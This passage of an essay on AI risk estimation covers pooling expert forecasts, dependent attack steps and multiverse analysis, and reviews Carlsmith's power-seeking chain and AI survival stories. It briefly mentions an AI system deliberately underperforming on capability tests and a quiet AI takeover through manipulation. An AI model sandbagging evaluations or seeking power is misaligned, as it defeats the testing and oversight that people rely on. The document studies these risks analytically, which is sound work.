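| Independent | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Two pairs, fully dependent within each pair | 0.01 | 100 |
| One actor in ten is skilled | 0.024 | 240 |
| All four fully dependent | 0.1 | 1,000 |

An analyst can avoid this error by asking experts for conditional probabilities, as SaferAI does. Experts then estimate how likely an actor is to complete each step, given that the actor has completed the earlier ones. In the mixed-skill case, the correct answers are 10%, 50%, 69% and 70%. They rise because each step filters out unskilled actors. Skilled actors are 10% of those who start, 70% of those who pass the first step, and 98% of those who pass the second. The four answers multiply to 0.024, so the analyst does not need to model skill separately.

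The method works only if the experts consider just the actors who remain at each step. An expert who answers 10% each time, because that is the overall success rate, repeats the original error. Records can lead to the same error if they cover everyone who tried a step, including people who would never have got that far in the attack.

Conditional questions about steps also don't capture links between p and the other parts of the formula. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models omit the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Suppose AI is equally likely to help attackers a little, giving 10 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, or a lot, giving 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance. The expected number of successes a year is the average of 0.01 and 1, or 0.505. Multiplying the average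 number of attempts (55) by the average chance of success (0.55%) gives only 0.30.

A shared cause can also affect every scenario at once. All of SaferAI's estimates assume that tests measure the AI system's abilities accurately. If the testers failed to bring out its full ability, or the system deliberately performed badly, all the estimates would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if a model included the probability of this error, that probability would have more influence than any other input. For other shared causes, such as an attacker's skill, they suggest adding the cause to the model as a variable that affects several steps. If the cause is unknown, an analyst can use a copula, a function that links several probabilities without changing any of them individually. SaferAI's cyber models omit copulas for simplicity.

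When a scenario has alternative routes, positive dependence between them lowers the overall probability instead of raising it. Two routes that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance of success if they are independent, but only 10% if they always succeed or fail together. An analyst can't call independence a cautious assumption without checking how the steps and routes fit together. If experts have answered conditional questions properly, assuming independence is not a defensible alternative to using their answers. Where the strength of a dependence is unknown, the multiverse can include both a weak and a strong version.

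### Five experts, three averages

SaferAI collects its experts' judgements with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first answers alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. The group then discusses its disagreements, and everyone answers again. The experts don't have to agree, so their final estimates may still differ widely.

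Suppose five experts estimate how many times a year criminals will attempt a certain attack, and their final answers are 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 10. The median, or middle answer, is 0.2. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is 0.29. The arithmetic mean is 2.26. If one attempt in 200 does at least $1 billion of damage, the expected rates of such attacks are 0.001, 0.0014 and 0.011 a year. The scenario meets the invented case's limit of 0.002 if we use the median or the geometric mean, but the arithmetic mean gives a rate more than five times the limit.

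Changing one extreme answer shows how differently the three rules behave.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer is 1,000 instead of 10 | Lowest answer is 0.00001 instead of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Geometric mean | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.26 | 200 | 2.26 |

Using the median means treating extreme answers as probable mistakes whose exact size doesn't matter. Murray and colleagues use it to summarise the first round for discussion because it limits the influence of outliers. Its weakness is that an expert who gives an extreme answer may know something the others do not.

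The geometric mean suits experts who are estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. For probabilities, forecasters often apply it to the odds, p/(1 − p), so that 99.9% counts as much more confident than 99%. Jaime Sevilla, who studies forecasting methods, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default. It did better than the median and the arithmetic mean in two large comparisons he cites, and it gives the same result whether estimates are updated on new evidence before or after pooling. The forecasting group Samotsvety combined seven members' estimates of nuclear risk by dropping the highest and lowest for each component and taking the geometric mean of the rest. An ordinary geometric mean is zero if any one estimate is zero, however high the others are.

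The arithmetic mean fits a different situation, in which one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be the one. The expected number of attempts is then 2.26 a year, even though four of the five experts estimate 1 or fewer. Sevilla also prefers the arithmetic mean when the forecasts come from models whose assumptions can't all be true. The case for it is strongest when the limit is on an expected frequency, because a one-in-five chance of 10 attempts a year adds 2 to the expected number whatever the other experts believe. But the largest estimate can dominate the mean, so one expert who confuses attempts per year with attempts per decade could decide the result.

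The overall estimate also depends on whether the analyst averages the experts' answers before or after multiplying the steps together. Suppose one expert gives each of four steps a 10% chance and another gives each a 90% chance. Their totals are 0.01% and 65.61%, which have an arithmetic mean of about 33%. If the analyst averages the two answers for each step first, every step becomes 50% and the total is 6.25%. This second method assumes that each expert may be right about different steps, while averaging the totals assumes that one of them is right about the whole attack.

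For its final results, SaferAI runs a Monte Carlo simulation that keeps each expert's answers together. Each run picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws all the inputs from that expert's ranges. The average of the runs is therefore the arithmetic mean of the experts' separate results. SaferAI also uses an arithmetic mean when language models play the experts, though the models' estimates can differ from those of people.

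### The shape of the distribution

A Monte Carlo simulation needs a full distribution for each input, but the expert gives only a range and a best guess. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues fit a beta distribution, which allows only values between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attempts, they use a PERT distribution, a version of the beta with a lowest possible value a, a most likely value m and a highest possible value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. They adjust a and b until the curve matches the expert's stated confidence.

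A triangular distribution, another common choice, uses the same three values but has a mean of (a + m + b)/3. If a is 0.01, m is 0.2 and b is 10, the PERT mean is 1.8 and the triangular mean is 3.4. When b is this far above m, the mean depends heavily on how quickly the curve falls between them.

Both curves also stop at b. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, has no upper limit. Fitted to the five answers above, it has a median equal to their geometric mean, 0.29, but a mean of 8.1. It gives about a 1% chance of more than 100 attempts a year. An analyst who prefers the geometric mean because the errors seem symmetrical on a logarithmic scale may therefore get a higher expected value than one who takes the arithmetic mean. The 8.1 is fragile because five answers are too few to estimate such a tail well, but ending the curve at 10 is an equally strong assumption,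 since it treats 11 as impossible.

SaferAI's experts estimate an average, such as the mean damage per successful attack, and their ranges reflect uncertainty about that average. The simulation does not represent how damage varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues warn that this probably underestimates risk where a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately. That variation is essential for a limit on attacks that do at least $1 billion of damage, because if the average attack does $10 million of damage, the share that reaches $1 billion could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 1%.

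### Six premises and 42 forecasts

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke a scenario of losing control over AI into six premises and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation.
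2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage, of more than $1 trillion.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the six gave a risk of about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to about 10%. His reviewers' own figures varied widely.

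Critics have argued that some of these steps are not necessary. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives. The second premise would then be helpful but not necessary, and SaferAI's rules exclude such steps. At a workshop on a computer model of the argument, participants found that the $1 trillion damage threshold did not fit well with a quiet takeover, in which AI systems gain control through legitimate means or manipulation. If a catastrophe can happen without one of the steps, multiplying by that step's probability makes the total too low.

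In 2022, a health economist asked 42 readers of online forums and a blog about AI risk to estimate each step in an adapted version of Carlsmith's chain. It assumed that advanced AI would be invented, set no deadline for catastrophe, and counted only catastrophes caused by out-of-control AI. To combine the answers, he borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humans see no signs of alien civilisations. A program picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the odds across these simulated forecasts corresponded to a risk of 1.6%.

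The same survey supports much higher figures.

| How the 42 people's answers are combined | Risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Mix answers at random between people, then arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| As above, but drop the top and bottom tenth of answers for each step, then geometric mean of the odds | About 7% |
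| Multiply each person's own answers, then geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |
| Mix answers at random between people, then geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

The economist argued that the figure was low because high answers in a chain do not cancel out low ones. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth step cannot raise that, even at 100%. About half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, while around 5% were at 50% or more. He concluded that the risk is probably low, but stressed that even 1.6% would be too high for comfort.

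His arithmetic is right, but it doesn't explain the whole drop. If the program draws the answer for each step independently, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's 9.65%. The fall from 9.65% to 1.6% comes entirely from taking a different average of the same simulated forecasts.

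Several readers objected to that average. The essay's own figures gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk exceeded 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the expected risk, which is more than 1.6%. The economist replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and that any single average hides what matters. He compared the situation to buying a house whose wiring is either safe or has a 50% chance of causing a fire each year. The owner would act differently in each case, and so should find out which it is rather than rely on an average risk.

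That is a good argument for more research, but it doesn't justify the 1.6% estimate. If the simulated forecasts are possible worlds with known chances, the overall probability of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean. If they are noisy opinions about one world, the geometric mean is defensible, but then the fact that half of them are below 3% doesn't mean that the world has a 50% chance of being low-risk.

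Another objection was that people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about others, and randomly mixing different people's answers removes this correlation. The same problem arose with the skilled attackers, except that they differed in ability rather than outlook. The economist replied that the correlations he found mostly involved one step, and that merging steps did not change the overall pattern. Even so, keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to about 17%.

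The extreme answers had a large effect too. When a reader asked about them, the economist dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step, and the result rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He agreed that this was an important limitation he had overlooked. He had already changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because those probabilities correspond to odds of zero and infinity. As a result, a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

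### Changing the order of events

Readers also complained that the exercise depended on a chain in which every step had to go wrong. The economist agreed that the structure needed separate study. In 2023 he published a second essay that used the same survey but changed which events could come first.

In Carlsmith's chain, the catastrophe happens only if every premise holds, and timing plays little part. The second essay treats the future as a race between an AI catastrophe, a reliable method of keeping AI under control, and an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war. Whichever comes first prevents the others. To isolate the effect of timing, the economist fixed the probability of each step at its average and varied only the dates, drawn at random from the survey.

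The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The survey's median date was between 2054 and 2057 for such a catastrophe and 2060 for solving the control problem, so a model that used only medians would always have the solution arrive a few years too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first, and random draws include those cases. The risk roughly halved if AI arrived in 2070 instead of 2024, because researchers had more time.

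The gain in safety is smaller than the drop suggests, because in some of the simulated futures another disaster happened before the AI catastrophe could. The economist also listed ways his model was worse than Carlsmith's. His model treats the control problem as something researchers solve once and completely, and it assumes they lack time, when they might lack money or skill. The forecasts are also several years old and came from people who chose to answer a survey on a subject that already worried many of them. Both essays are of little use as estimates of today's risk.

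They are more useful as examples of modelling freedom. Changing the order of events lowered the result by about a third, whereas pooling the same survey in different ways changed it by a factor of nearly 12. The timing model also needed dates, which the original chain did not have, so an analyst who wants both structures in a multiverse has to ask the experts for dates from the start.

### Listing the ways to survive

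*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead starts with four ways humanity might avoid destruction. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If alignment succeeds, powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. If oversight succeeds, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy it. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed.

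An optimist who gives each of the four safeguards a 90% chance of working gets a risk of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is 6,561 times higher. Giving each a 50% chance yields 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who is most hopeful about alignment and gives the safeguards chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, for a risk of 21.6%. They conclude that a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Even someone who thinks a plateau is 80% likely must see a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works to keep the total at 5%.

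They base their case on the difficulty of each route. A ban would have to hold worldwide even though each country has reason to break it. Oversight would have to work for the thousands of years they consider, so small risks would add up. For instance, a 0.1% chance of failure each year amounts to 1% over a decade but 63% over a thousand years.

Cappelen and colleagues leave "other survival stories" out of the calculation, and missing a way to survive makes the estimated risk too high. For example, if a fifth safeguard had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the 6.25% would fall to 5%. SaferAI's leak of zero is a similar omission with the opposite effect, because missing an attacker's route to success makes the estimated risk too low.

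Carlsmith's chain has the same logical form, since the failure of any one of its six premises prevents a catastrophe. But the two treat unlisted possibilities differently. Carlsmith's calculation counts any future outside the chain as safe, while the taxonomy counts any future without one of its four safeguards as a catastrophe.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about AI, proposed the reverse structure. He argued that catastrophe is the default and that humanity survives only if a series of things all go right. An expert who has no idea and answers 50% to every question would put the risk at 1.6% (0.5⁶) if six steps must all go wrong, 6.25% (0.5⁴) if four safeguards must all fail, and 98.4% (1 − 0.5⁶) if six things must all go right for survival.

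An analyst cannot put these structures on one specification curve as published. Carlsmith's estimate covers the period to 2070, whereas the taxonomy covers thousands of years and counts a drastic, lasting fall in population as a failure to survive. The analyst would first have to rewrite the structures to cover the same harm and period, then ask the experts for new estimates.

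## Deciding which options are defensible

The main objection to multiverse analysis arises because someone has to decide which options to include. A single extreme option can make the spread much wider, so choosing the list is itself a modelling decision. Rohrer and colleagues warn that every researcher may end up with their own multiverse, and cite a dispute over teenagers and digital technology. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran a specification-curve analysis on three datasets and concluded that any link between teenagers' technology use and well-being was small. Jean Twenge and colleagues doubted some of the choices, ran their own specification curve on the same datasets, and in 2022 reported a substantial negative association for girls' use of social media. Orben and Przybylski had run thousands of specifications, so a large multiverse is as open to this objection as a small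 one.

### Three types of decision

*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) sorts analytic decisions into three types. In a Type E (equivalence) decision, the analyst has good reason to expect the options to give practically the same answer, so the choice between them is arbitrary. In a Type N (nonequivalence) decision, some options are better than others, or they measure different things. In a Type U (uncertainty) decision, the analyst can't tell whether the options are equivalent, or suspects that one is better without knowing which. Only equivalent options belong together in one multiverse. The analyst should usually drop options that are clearly worse and examine uncertain ones in separate analyses.

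Two options are not equivalent if they estimate different effects, if one gives a less precise estimate, or if one measures the same thing less well. Orben and Przybylski's study has the last problem, because it used more than 15,000 shortened measures of well-being, made from single questions or small groups of questions. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that one question from a 25-item questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.14, compared with about 0.80 for the full questionnaire. A reliability of 0.14 means that only about 14% of the variation in answers is signal rather than noise. Noisy measures tend to make a real association look weaker.

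Del Giudice and Gangestad also simulated data for an imaginary study of whether inflammation causes depression, and set the true effect at 0.20, where 0 means no effect. An indiscriminate analyst could measure inflammation in 19 ways, adjust for 16 combinations of other variables and treat outliers in four ways, which makes 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were statistically significant. They then dropped the options that were weak on theoretical or measurement grounds. They were still unsure whether fatigue results from both inflammation and depression or is a link between them, so they ran six specifications under each assumption. The estimates ran from 0.14 to 0.16 with the correct assumption and from −0.04 to 0.01 with the wrong one. The large multiverse had hidden a real effect, and whether the smaller ones detected it depended on the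 assumption about fatigue.

However, applying this rule strictly to a risk estimate would remove most of what the analyst wants to examine, because equivalent options give nearly the same result and a curve made only of them would be almost flat. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates equivalence from defensibility. An analysis is defensible if it could pass peer review as the only analysis in a paper. For instance, researchers can score a test by the share of correct answers or by a measure that corrects for response bias. Both are defensible, but they measure different things.

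For a risk estimate, the list should include any defensible option that estimates the stated quantity. Analysts can then use Del Giudice and Gangestad's types to decide how to present each option. Equivalent options can share a curve without comment, while uncertain ones need separate curves or clear marks so that readers can see how much of the spread comes from each unresolved question.

### Applying the test to risk estimates

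| Choice | Equivalent | Not equivalent | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Two ways of grouping the same attacks by sector | Leaving out a kind of attack that already happens often | Including or omitting a new kind of attack that some experts expect |
| Baseline | Two sets of records of similar quality on the same crimes | A baseline other than the one the limit specifies | No AI or existing AI models, if the limit specifies neither |
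| Steps | Including or omitting a step that almost always succeeds | Treating steps as independent when attackers' skill affects them all | A weak or a strong link between steps |
| Pooling | Two sets of random draws from the same experts' ranges | A geometric mean when one expert has answered zero | An arithmetic or a geometric mean, if experts may be either noisy or rival |

An option can move between columns as circumstances change. Assuming that the steps are independent is reasonable if they depend on unrelated things, such as an employee's carelessness and the age of a server. It isn't defensible once the analyst knows of a shared cause. In the earlier example with skilled and unskilled attackers, assuming independence made the result 240 times too low.

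The test also rules out some common reasons. SaferAI set the leak term to zero to keep its first models simple, but an analyst who wants to include zero among the defensible options needs a reason based on how attacks happen, such as evidence that attackers rarely succeed by an unlisted route. Likewise, dropping a scenario as "too speculative" amounts to estimating its risk at zero, so the analyst has to argue that the risk is negligible compared with the limit.

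### Lists that are too long or too short

Del Giudice and Gangestad calculate that if five decisions each have one sound option and one weak one, only one of the 32 possible specifications (3%) uses sound options throughout. With a second weak option for each decision, the share falls to 0.4%.

In psychology, the main danger is that weak specifications distort the median, but in a risk multiverse a single weak option can mislead readers by widening the spread, which depends only on the highest and lowest results. Suppose all the sound specifications give between 0.003 and 0.006 attacks a year, above the invented limit of 0.002. Someone then adds a weak option that divides every result by 20. The lowest result falls to 0.00015, the spread rises from 2 to 40, and half of the specifications fall under the limit. A reader could easily conclude that the estimate is too uncertain to use, even though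 every sound specification puts the model over the limit.

In a similar case from political research, Ganslmeier and Vlandas concluded from a multiverse analysis of 3.6 billion combinations that results varied widely. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg reanalysed it in 2025 with one clearly defined target. Many of the models were no longer justified for that target, and Rohrer and colleagues report that those models had produced much of the variability.

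A list of options can be long and still too narrow. Linde and colleagues imagine averaging a billion observations a million times, leaving out a different ordinary observation each time. The results would agree almost perfectly but show nothing about the choices that matter. A risk analyst could make the same mistake by using ten scenario lists that differ only in one minor attack.

Linde and colleagues suggest checking that the list includes decisions about which data to use, how to turn them into measurements, and which statistical method to apply. They also recommend looking for decisions nobody made consciously, such as software defaults. In a risk model, the choice of scenarios and baseline is a data decision, the choice of AI capability indicators is a measurement decision, and the choice of pooling rule is a method decision. An analysis with ten pooling rules and one baseline would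 look thorough but could miss a large source of variation, since changing the baseline alone changed the result tenfold in the earlier payment-system example. A short list may just as easily result from haste or habit as from a developer's wish for a low number.

### Combinations that contradict each other

Two options can each be defensible but make no sense together. Short and colleagues give the example of removing outliers aggressively from a small sample and then fitting a complex model to what remains. They recommend judging whole specifications as well as single options, and recording why any combination was rejected. In Saraceno and Calcagnì's formal account, the admissible set can exclude combinations that are invalid, unjustified or redundant.

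In risk models, contradictions often come from counting something twice. If experts estimate each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, their answers already include the dependence between steps, and a separate correction would count it again. Similarly, an expert's overall estimate of an attack's chance of success already covers unlisted routes, so adding a leak term for those routes would overstate the risk. Data can also fail to match the scenario being modeled. If the baseline is a world with existing AI models, an analyst can't use records from before attackers widely used AI without adjusting them.

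Suppose an analyst can use one overall estimate or several steps, a leak of zero or 2%, and a weak or strong link between steps. These options make eight combinations. The two that add a 2% leak to the overall estimate are contradictory. The other two with an overall estimate are identical because there are no steps to link, so the analyst keeps one of them, which leaves five specifications in total.

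### A procedure for fixing the list

A good procedure for listing the defensible options makes it hard to shape the list around a desired result, although no procedure can make the list neutral. Such a procedure could have six steps.

1. The analyst states the quantity and writes the first list before collecting expert estimates or calculating anything.
2. Each option gets a written reason that refers to the attack, the evidence or the wording of the limit.
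3. Critics and supporters of the estimate propose further options separately, without seeing each other's lists.
4. Both groups may veto any option, with a reason. If everyone accepts the veto, the analyst removes the option. Otherwise it stays on the list, marked as disputed.
5. The analyst removes contradictory combinations and publishes the list with all the vetoes.
6. The analyst runs every remaining specification and reports the results with and without the disputed options.

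Parts of this have precedents. Short and colleagues advise researchers to register the list of specifications and how they chose it, and describe a software tool that records the decisions. Linde and colleagues favour registered reports, in which independent experts review the plan and can reject options before the analysis begins. Del Giudice and Gangestad address the worry about cherry-picking by requiring researchers to justify each classification in detail with theory or evidence.

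A veto should not remove an option automatically. If it did, supporters and opponents of a release could each strike out every option that moved the estimate against their position. When the two sides veto each other's preferred option and no undisputed option remains, as might happen with the two baselines, the analyst should publish a separate curve for each disputed option.

The invented case shows why it helps to report results with and without disputed options.

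| Options on the list | Added attacks per year | Spread | Compared with the limit of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0004 to 0.0040 | 10 | Both sides |
| All except counting the grid alone | 0.0019 to 0.0040 | 2.1 | Both sides |
| All except the baseline without AI | 0.0004 to 0.0019 | 4.8 | All under |

Vetoing the grid-only option reduces the spread the most, but the results still fall on both sides of the limit. Vetoing the baseline without AI leaves a wider spread but puts every result under the limit. A reader who saw only the spreads would therefore misjudge which dispute matters. Six disputed options would produce 64 possible lists, too many to discuss. The analyst could instead report the full list, the list of undisputed options, and that list with each disputed option added in turn.

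Even an analyst who writes the list early can foresee how some options will affect the result. Adding a scenario, for example, will not lower total risk. Other problems appear only when the answers arrive, such as an expert who answers zero. Late changes are acceptable if the analyst labels them and the reason doesn't depend on the final result. In their simulated study, Del Giudice and Gangestad questioned one marker of inflammation because it barely correlated with the other markers, without checking whether it predicted depression, the effect under study. A risk analyst could likewise exclude an expert for misunderstanding the unit of measurement, but not for giving a high estimate.

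### An audit of ten papers by AI agents

AI can now do much of the writing and screening of a list of options. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents to audit ten empirical papers from the archive of a leading management journal. They drew five at random and hand-picked the other five, so the results don't represent the journal as a whole.

For each paper, one agent first reproduced the published estimates. Another listed every plausible option for each decision, including ones it suspected were wrong, and had to tie each to a named file or variable. A separate agent then rated the options valid, questionable or invalid, using criteria based on the three conditions that Simonsohn and his co-authors set for a reasonable specification. That agent also chose the test of statistical significance before any agent had run the alternatives. Further agents wrote the code,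 checked it and compared the results with the authors' statements.

The agents listed 1,857 options, between 138 and 266 per paper. They rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. For each paper, they crossed the valid options for the four to eight most important decisions, held the other decisions fixed, and added a limited number of questionable options. This produced 1,755 estimates across the ten papers. The analysis cost between $28 and $96 per paper and typically took the agents about three hours.

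A specification supported a finding if its estimate was statistically significant and in the same direction as the published one. There were twelve findings in total because two of the papers had two each.

| Share of specifications that supported the finding | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| More than half | 2 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 |
| Under 20%, but not zero | 5 |
| None | 2 |

The direction of the effect was more robust, with most specifications agreeing with the published direction for ten of the twelve findings. But the support rates can mislead. One paper had support from 47% of specifications, but 90 of the 91 supporting specifications also showed an apparent effect before the treatment. Another had support from only 9%, but a second method in the same paper gave much stronger evidence.

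Gao and Xiao repeated the process with another company's model. The two models gave the same rating to 221 of 334 matched options (66%) and reached the same overall verdict on six papers. On three others, the models chose different tests of significance, and for one of these the support rate was 0% with the first model and 38% with the second. On the tenth, the second model never proposed an adjustment for existing trends that the first had applied in every specification, and the support rate was 46%, up from 10% with the first. So even with automated screening, the list of options depends on who or what wrote it. Gao and Xiao recommend combining proposals from several models.

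### How far the screening carries over to risk models

The same division of labour would work well in risk analysis. An analyst can have one agent propose options and another challenge them, and can require a source for each option. Agents can also check whether an option estimates the stated quantity, duplicates another or contradicts the rest of the specification. Checking the code matters too, since the reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems.

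However, many of the audit's most persuasive rulings relied on data. One paper studied a randomly assigned treatment, so the agents could randomly reassign it and rerun the analysis with no real effect present. The published method still produced, on average, about four-fifths of the reported estimate. A model of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way, because nobody can rerun history to see whether it would estimate a risk where none exists.

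Simulation can replace part of this check. An analyst can generate data from invented attackers with a known success rate and see which options recover that rate. The independence assumption would fail such a test if the invented attackers differed in skill. Simulation can expose logical errors in the decomposition or pooling, but it can't show whether real attackers resemble the invented ones. Where a step has real records, such as how often employees fall for deceptive emails, the analyst can compare the options with them.

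The scenarios and baseline would be harder to screen. The two models in the audit agreed on 74% of options about statistical methods, but on only 60% of those about what to measure and in whom. Choosing scenarios and a baseline is more like deciding what to measure and in whom, and without a dataset to consult, agreement would probably be lower. Agents may also share blind spots, so people should add to the list as well. In an earlier pilot by Gao and Xiao, 150 agents independently analysed the same stock-market data. All fitted a trend line, and none used an approach based on relative changes, which 58% of human teams had chosen in a similar study.

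### What a panel can settle

Critics can reply, with some justification, that this only moves the problem, because defensibility is itself a matter of expert opinion. Linde and colleagues struggled to classify the choice of model in one of their own case studies, which used AI to detect personality traits in German politicians' public statements. The original researchers had chosen the model with the highest accuracy score. If that score made it the better option, the alternatives did not belong in the multiverse. Linde and colleagues eventually treated the models as equivalent, partly because the score did not show whether errors were concentrated in particular parties, which could bias the later analysis. They accept that others could object to their reasons.

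A panel can still establish whether an option estimates the right quantity, whether two options contradict each other, and whether a set of records covers the crimes it is supposed to cover, because both sides can check the answers. It can't determine by technical argument which baseline a vaguely worded limit should use, because whoever set the limit has to decide that. It also can't establish how likely an unprecedented attack is, or consider an option that none of its members has thought of. Short and colleagues note that expert panels are limited by their members' knowledge, and that relying on published work instead introduces publication bias.

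Agreement within a panel can also be misleading. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, written reviews from other agents barely reduced disagreement. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, the range of estimates shrank by 80% to 99% among agents whose methods converged, mostly because they copied. On the question about trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Human experts may be less suggestible, but this result is a good reason to collect proposals and vetoes in writing before any discussion.

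The reply is also weaker against a published list than against a single estimate. Adding options can widen the range of results but never narrow it. If the undisputed options already give results on both sides of the limit, adding more won't change that, so a critic would have to show that one of those options is indefensible. If all the results are on one side, a critic can name a missing option, and the analyst can run it and see whether any result crosses the limit.

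## Running every combination: a worked example

An analyst can put the choices described so far into one grid and calculate a result for every combination. In the example below, a developer wants to know how many attacks to expect in a year because of its model, counting only attacks that each do at least $1 billion of damage. The inputs are invented and come from the earlier examples on scenarios, baselines, steps and pooling.

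### The grid

The expected number of events per year is the product of four quantities:

events per year = scenarios × attempts per year × probability of success × share left after the baseline

Each quantity has three options.

| Choice | Lowest option | Middle option | Highest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Attempts per year in each scenario | 0.2 (median of five experts) | 0.2885 (geometric mean) | 2.262 (arithmetic mean) |
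| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.0001 (four independent steps) | 0.01 (two linked pairs of steps) | 0.024 (one attacker in ten is skilled) |
| Share left after the baseline | 0.1 (minus a world with rival models) | 0.8 (minus a world without AI) | 1 (nothing subtracted) |

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that all the scenarios are equally risky, that every successful attack does at least $1 billion of damage, and that the share left after the baseline is the same in every specification. We also assume that nobody yet has evidence of a shared cause behind the four steps, so independence remains a defensible option, and that the developer's limit doesn't specify a baseline. If the limit specified one, only 27 specifications would belong on the curve.

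Four choices with three options each make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 specifications. One specification uses three scenarios, the geometric mean, linked pairs and a baseline without AI, which gives 3 × 0.2885 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0069 events a year. The lowest result is 1 × 0.2 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or one event in 500,000 years. The highest is 6 × 2.262 × 0.024 × 1 = 0.33, or one event in about three years. The median is 0.0023, just above the limit of 0.002 from the first invented case. The highest result is about 160,000 times the lowest, a spread of 5.2 orders of magnitude, although no single choice changes the result by more than a factor of 240.

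### How much each choice contributes

Each result is the product of four quantities, one for each choice, so its logarithm is the sum of four terms. The analyst can measure how much each term varies.

| Choice | Highest option divided by lowest | Orders of magnitude | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 6 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Attempts | 11.3 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Probability of success | 240 | 2.4 | 68% |
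| Baseline | 10 | 1.0 | 13% |
| All four | About 160,000 | 5.2 | 100% |

(The rounded orders of magnitude add up to 5.3, and the exact ones to 5.2.)

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For the probability of success, the base-10 logarithms of the three options are −4, −2 and −1.62. Their mean is −2.54 and their variance is 1.09. The same calculation gives 0.10 for scenarios, 0.21 for attempts and 0.20 for the baseline. The total is 1.61, so the probability of success accounts for 68% of the variance. Its share of the orders of magnitude is less than half, because squaring gives extra weight to large distances.

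The developer can use these shares to see where more research would help most. Suppose it finds that attackers' skill affects all four steps, so it can no longer defend treating them as independent. Removing the independence option leaves 54 specifications and cuts the spread to a factor of about 1,600, or 3.2 orders of magnitude. The number of attempts then accounts for 39% of the variance and the baseline for 36%, while the share from the probability of success falls to 6%. The shares describe one list of equally weighted options, so the analyst has to recalculate them whenever the list changes.

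### Drawing and reading the curve

To draw the upper panel of the specification curve, the analyst sorts the 81 results from lowest to highest and plots them in positions 1 to 81 on the horizontal axis, with events per year on a logarithmic vertical axis. On a linear axis, 43 of the results would lie in the bottom 1% of the chart, too close together to tell apart. A horizontal line marks the limit. The lower panel has twelve rows, one for each option, and four marks below each result show which options it uses. The table below gives every tenth position on the curve.

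| Position | Events per year | Scenarios | Attempts | Steps | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 | 1 | Median | Independent | Rival models |
| 11 | 0.000029 | 1 | Geometric mean | Independent | Nothing subtracted |
| 21 | 0.00017 | 6 | Geometric mean | Independent | Nothing subtracted |
| 31 | 0.00087 | 3 | Geometric mean | Linked pairs | Rival models |
| 41 | 0.0023 | 1 | Geometric mean | Linked pairs | No AI |
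| 51 | 0.0068 | 3 | Arithmetic mean | Linked pairs | Rival models |
| 61 | 0.016 | 3 | Arithmetic mean | Skilled tenth | Rival models |
| 71 | 0.042 | 6 | Geometric mean | Skilled tenth | Nothing subtracted |
| 81 | 0.33 | 6 | Arithmetic mean | Skilled tenth | Nothing subtracted |

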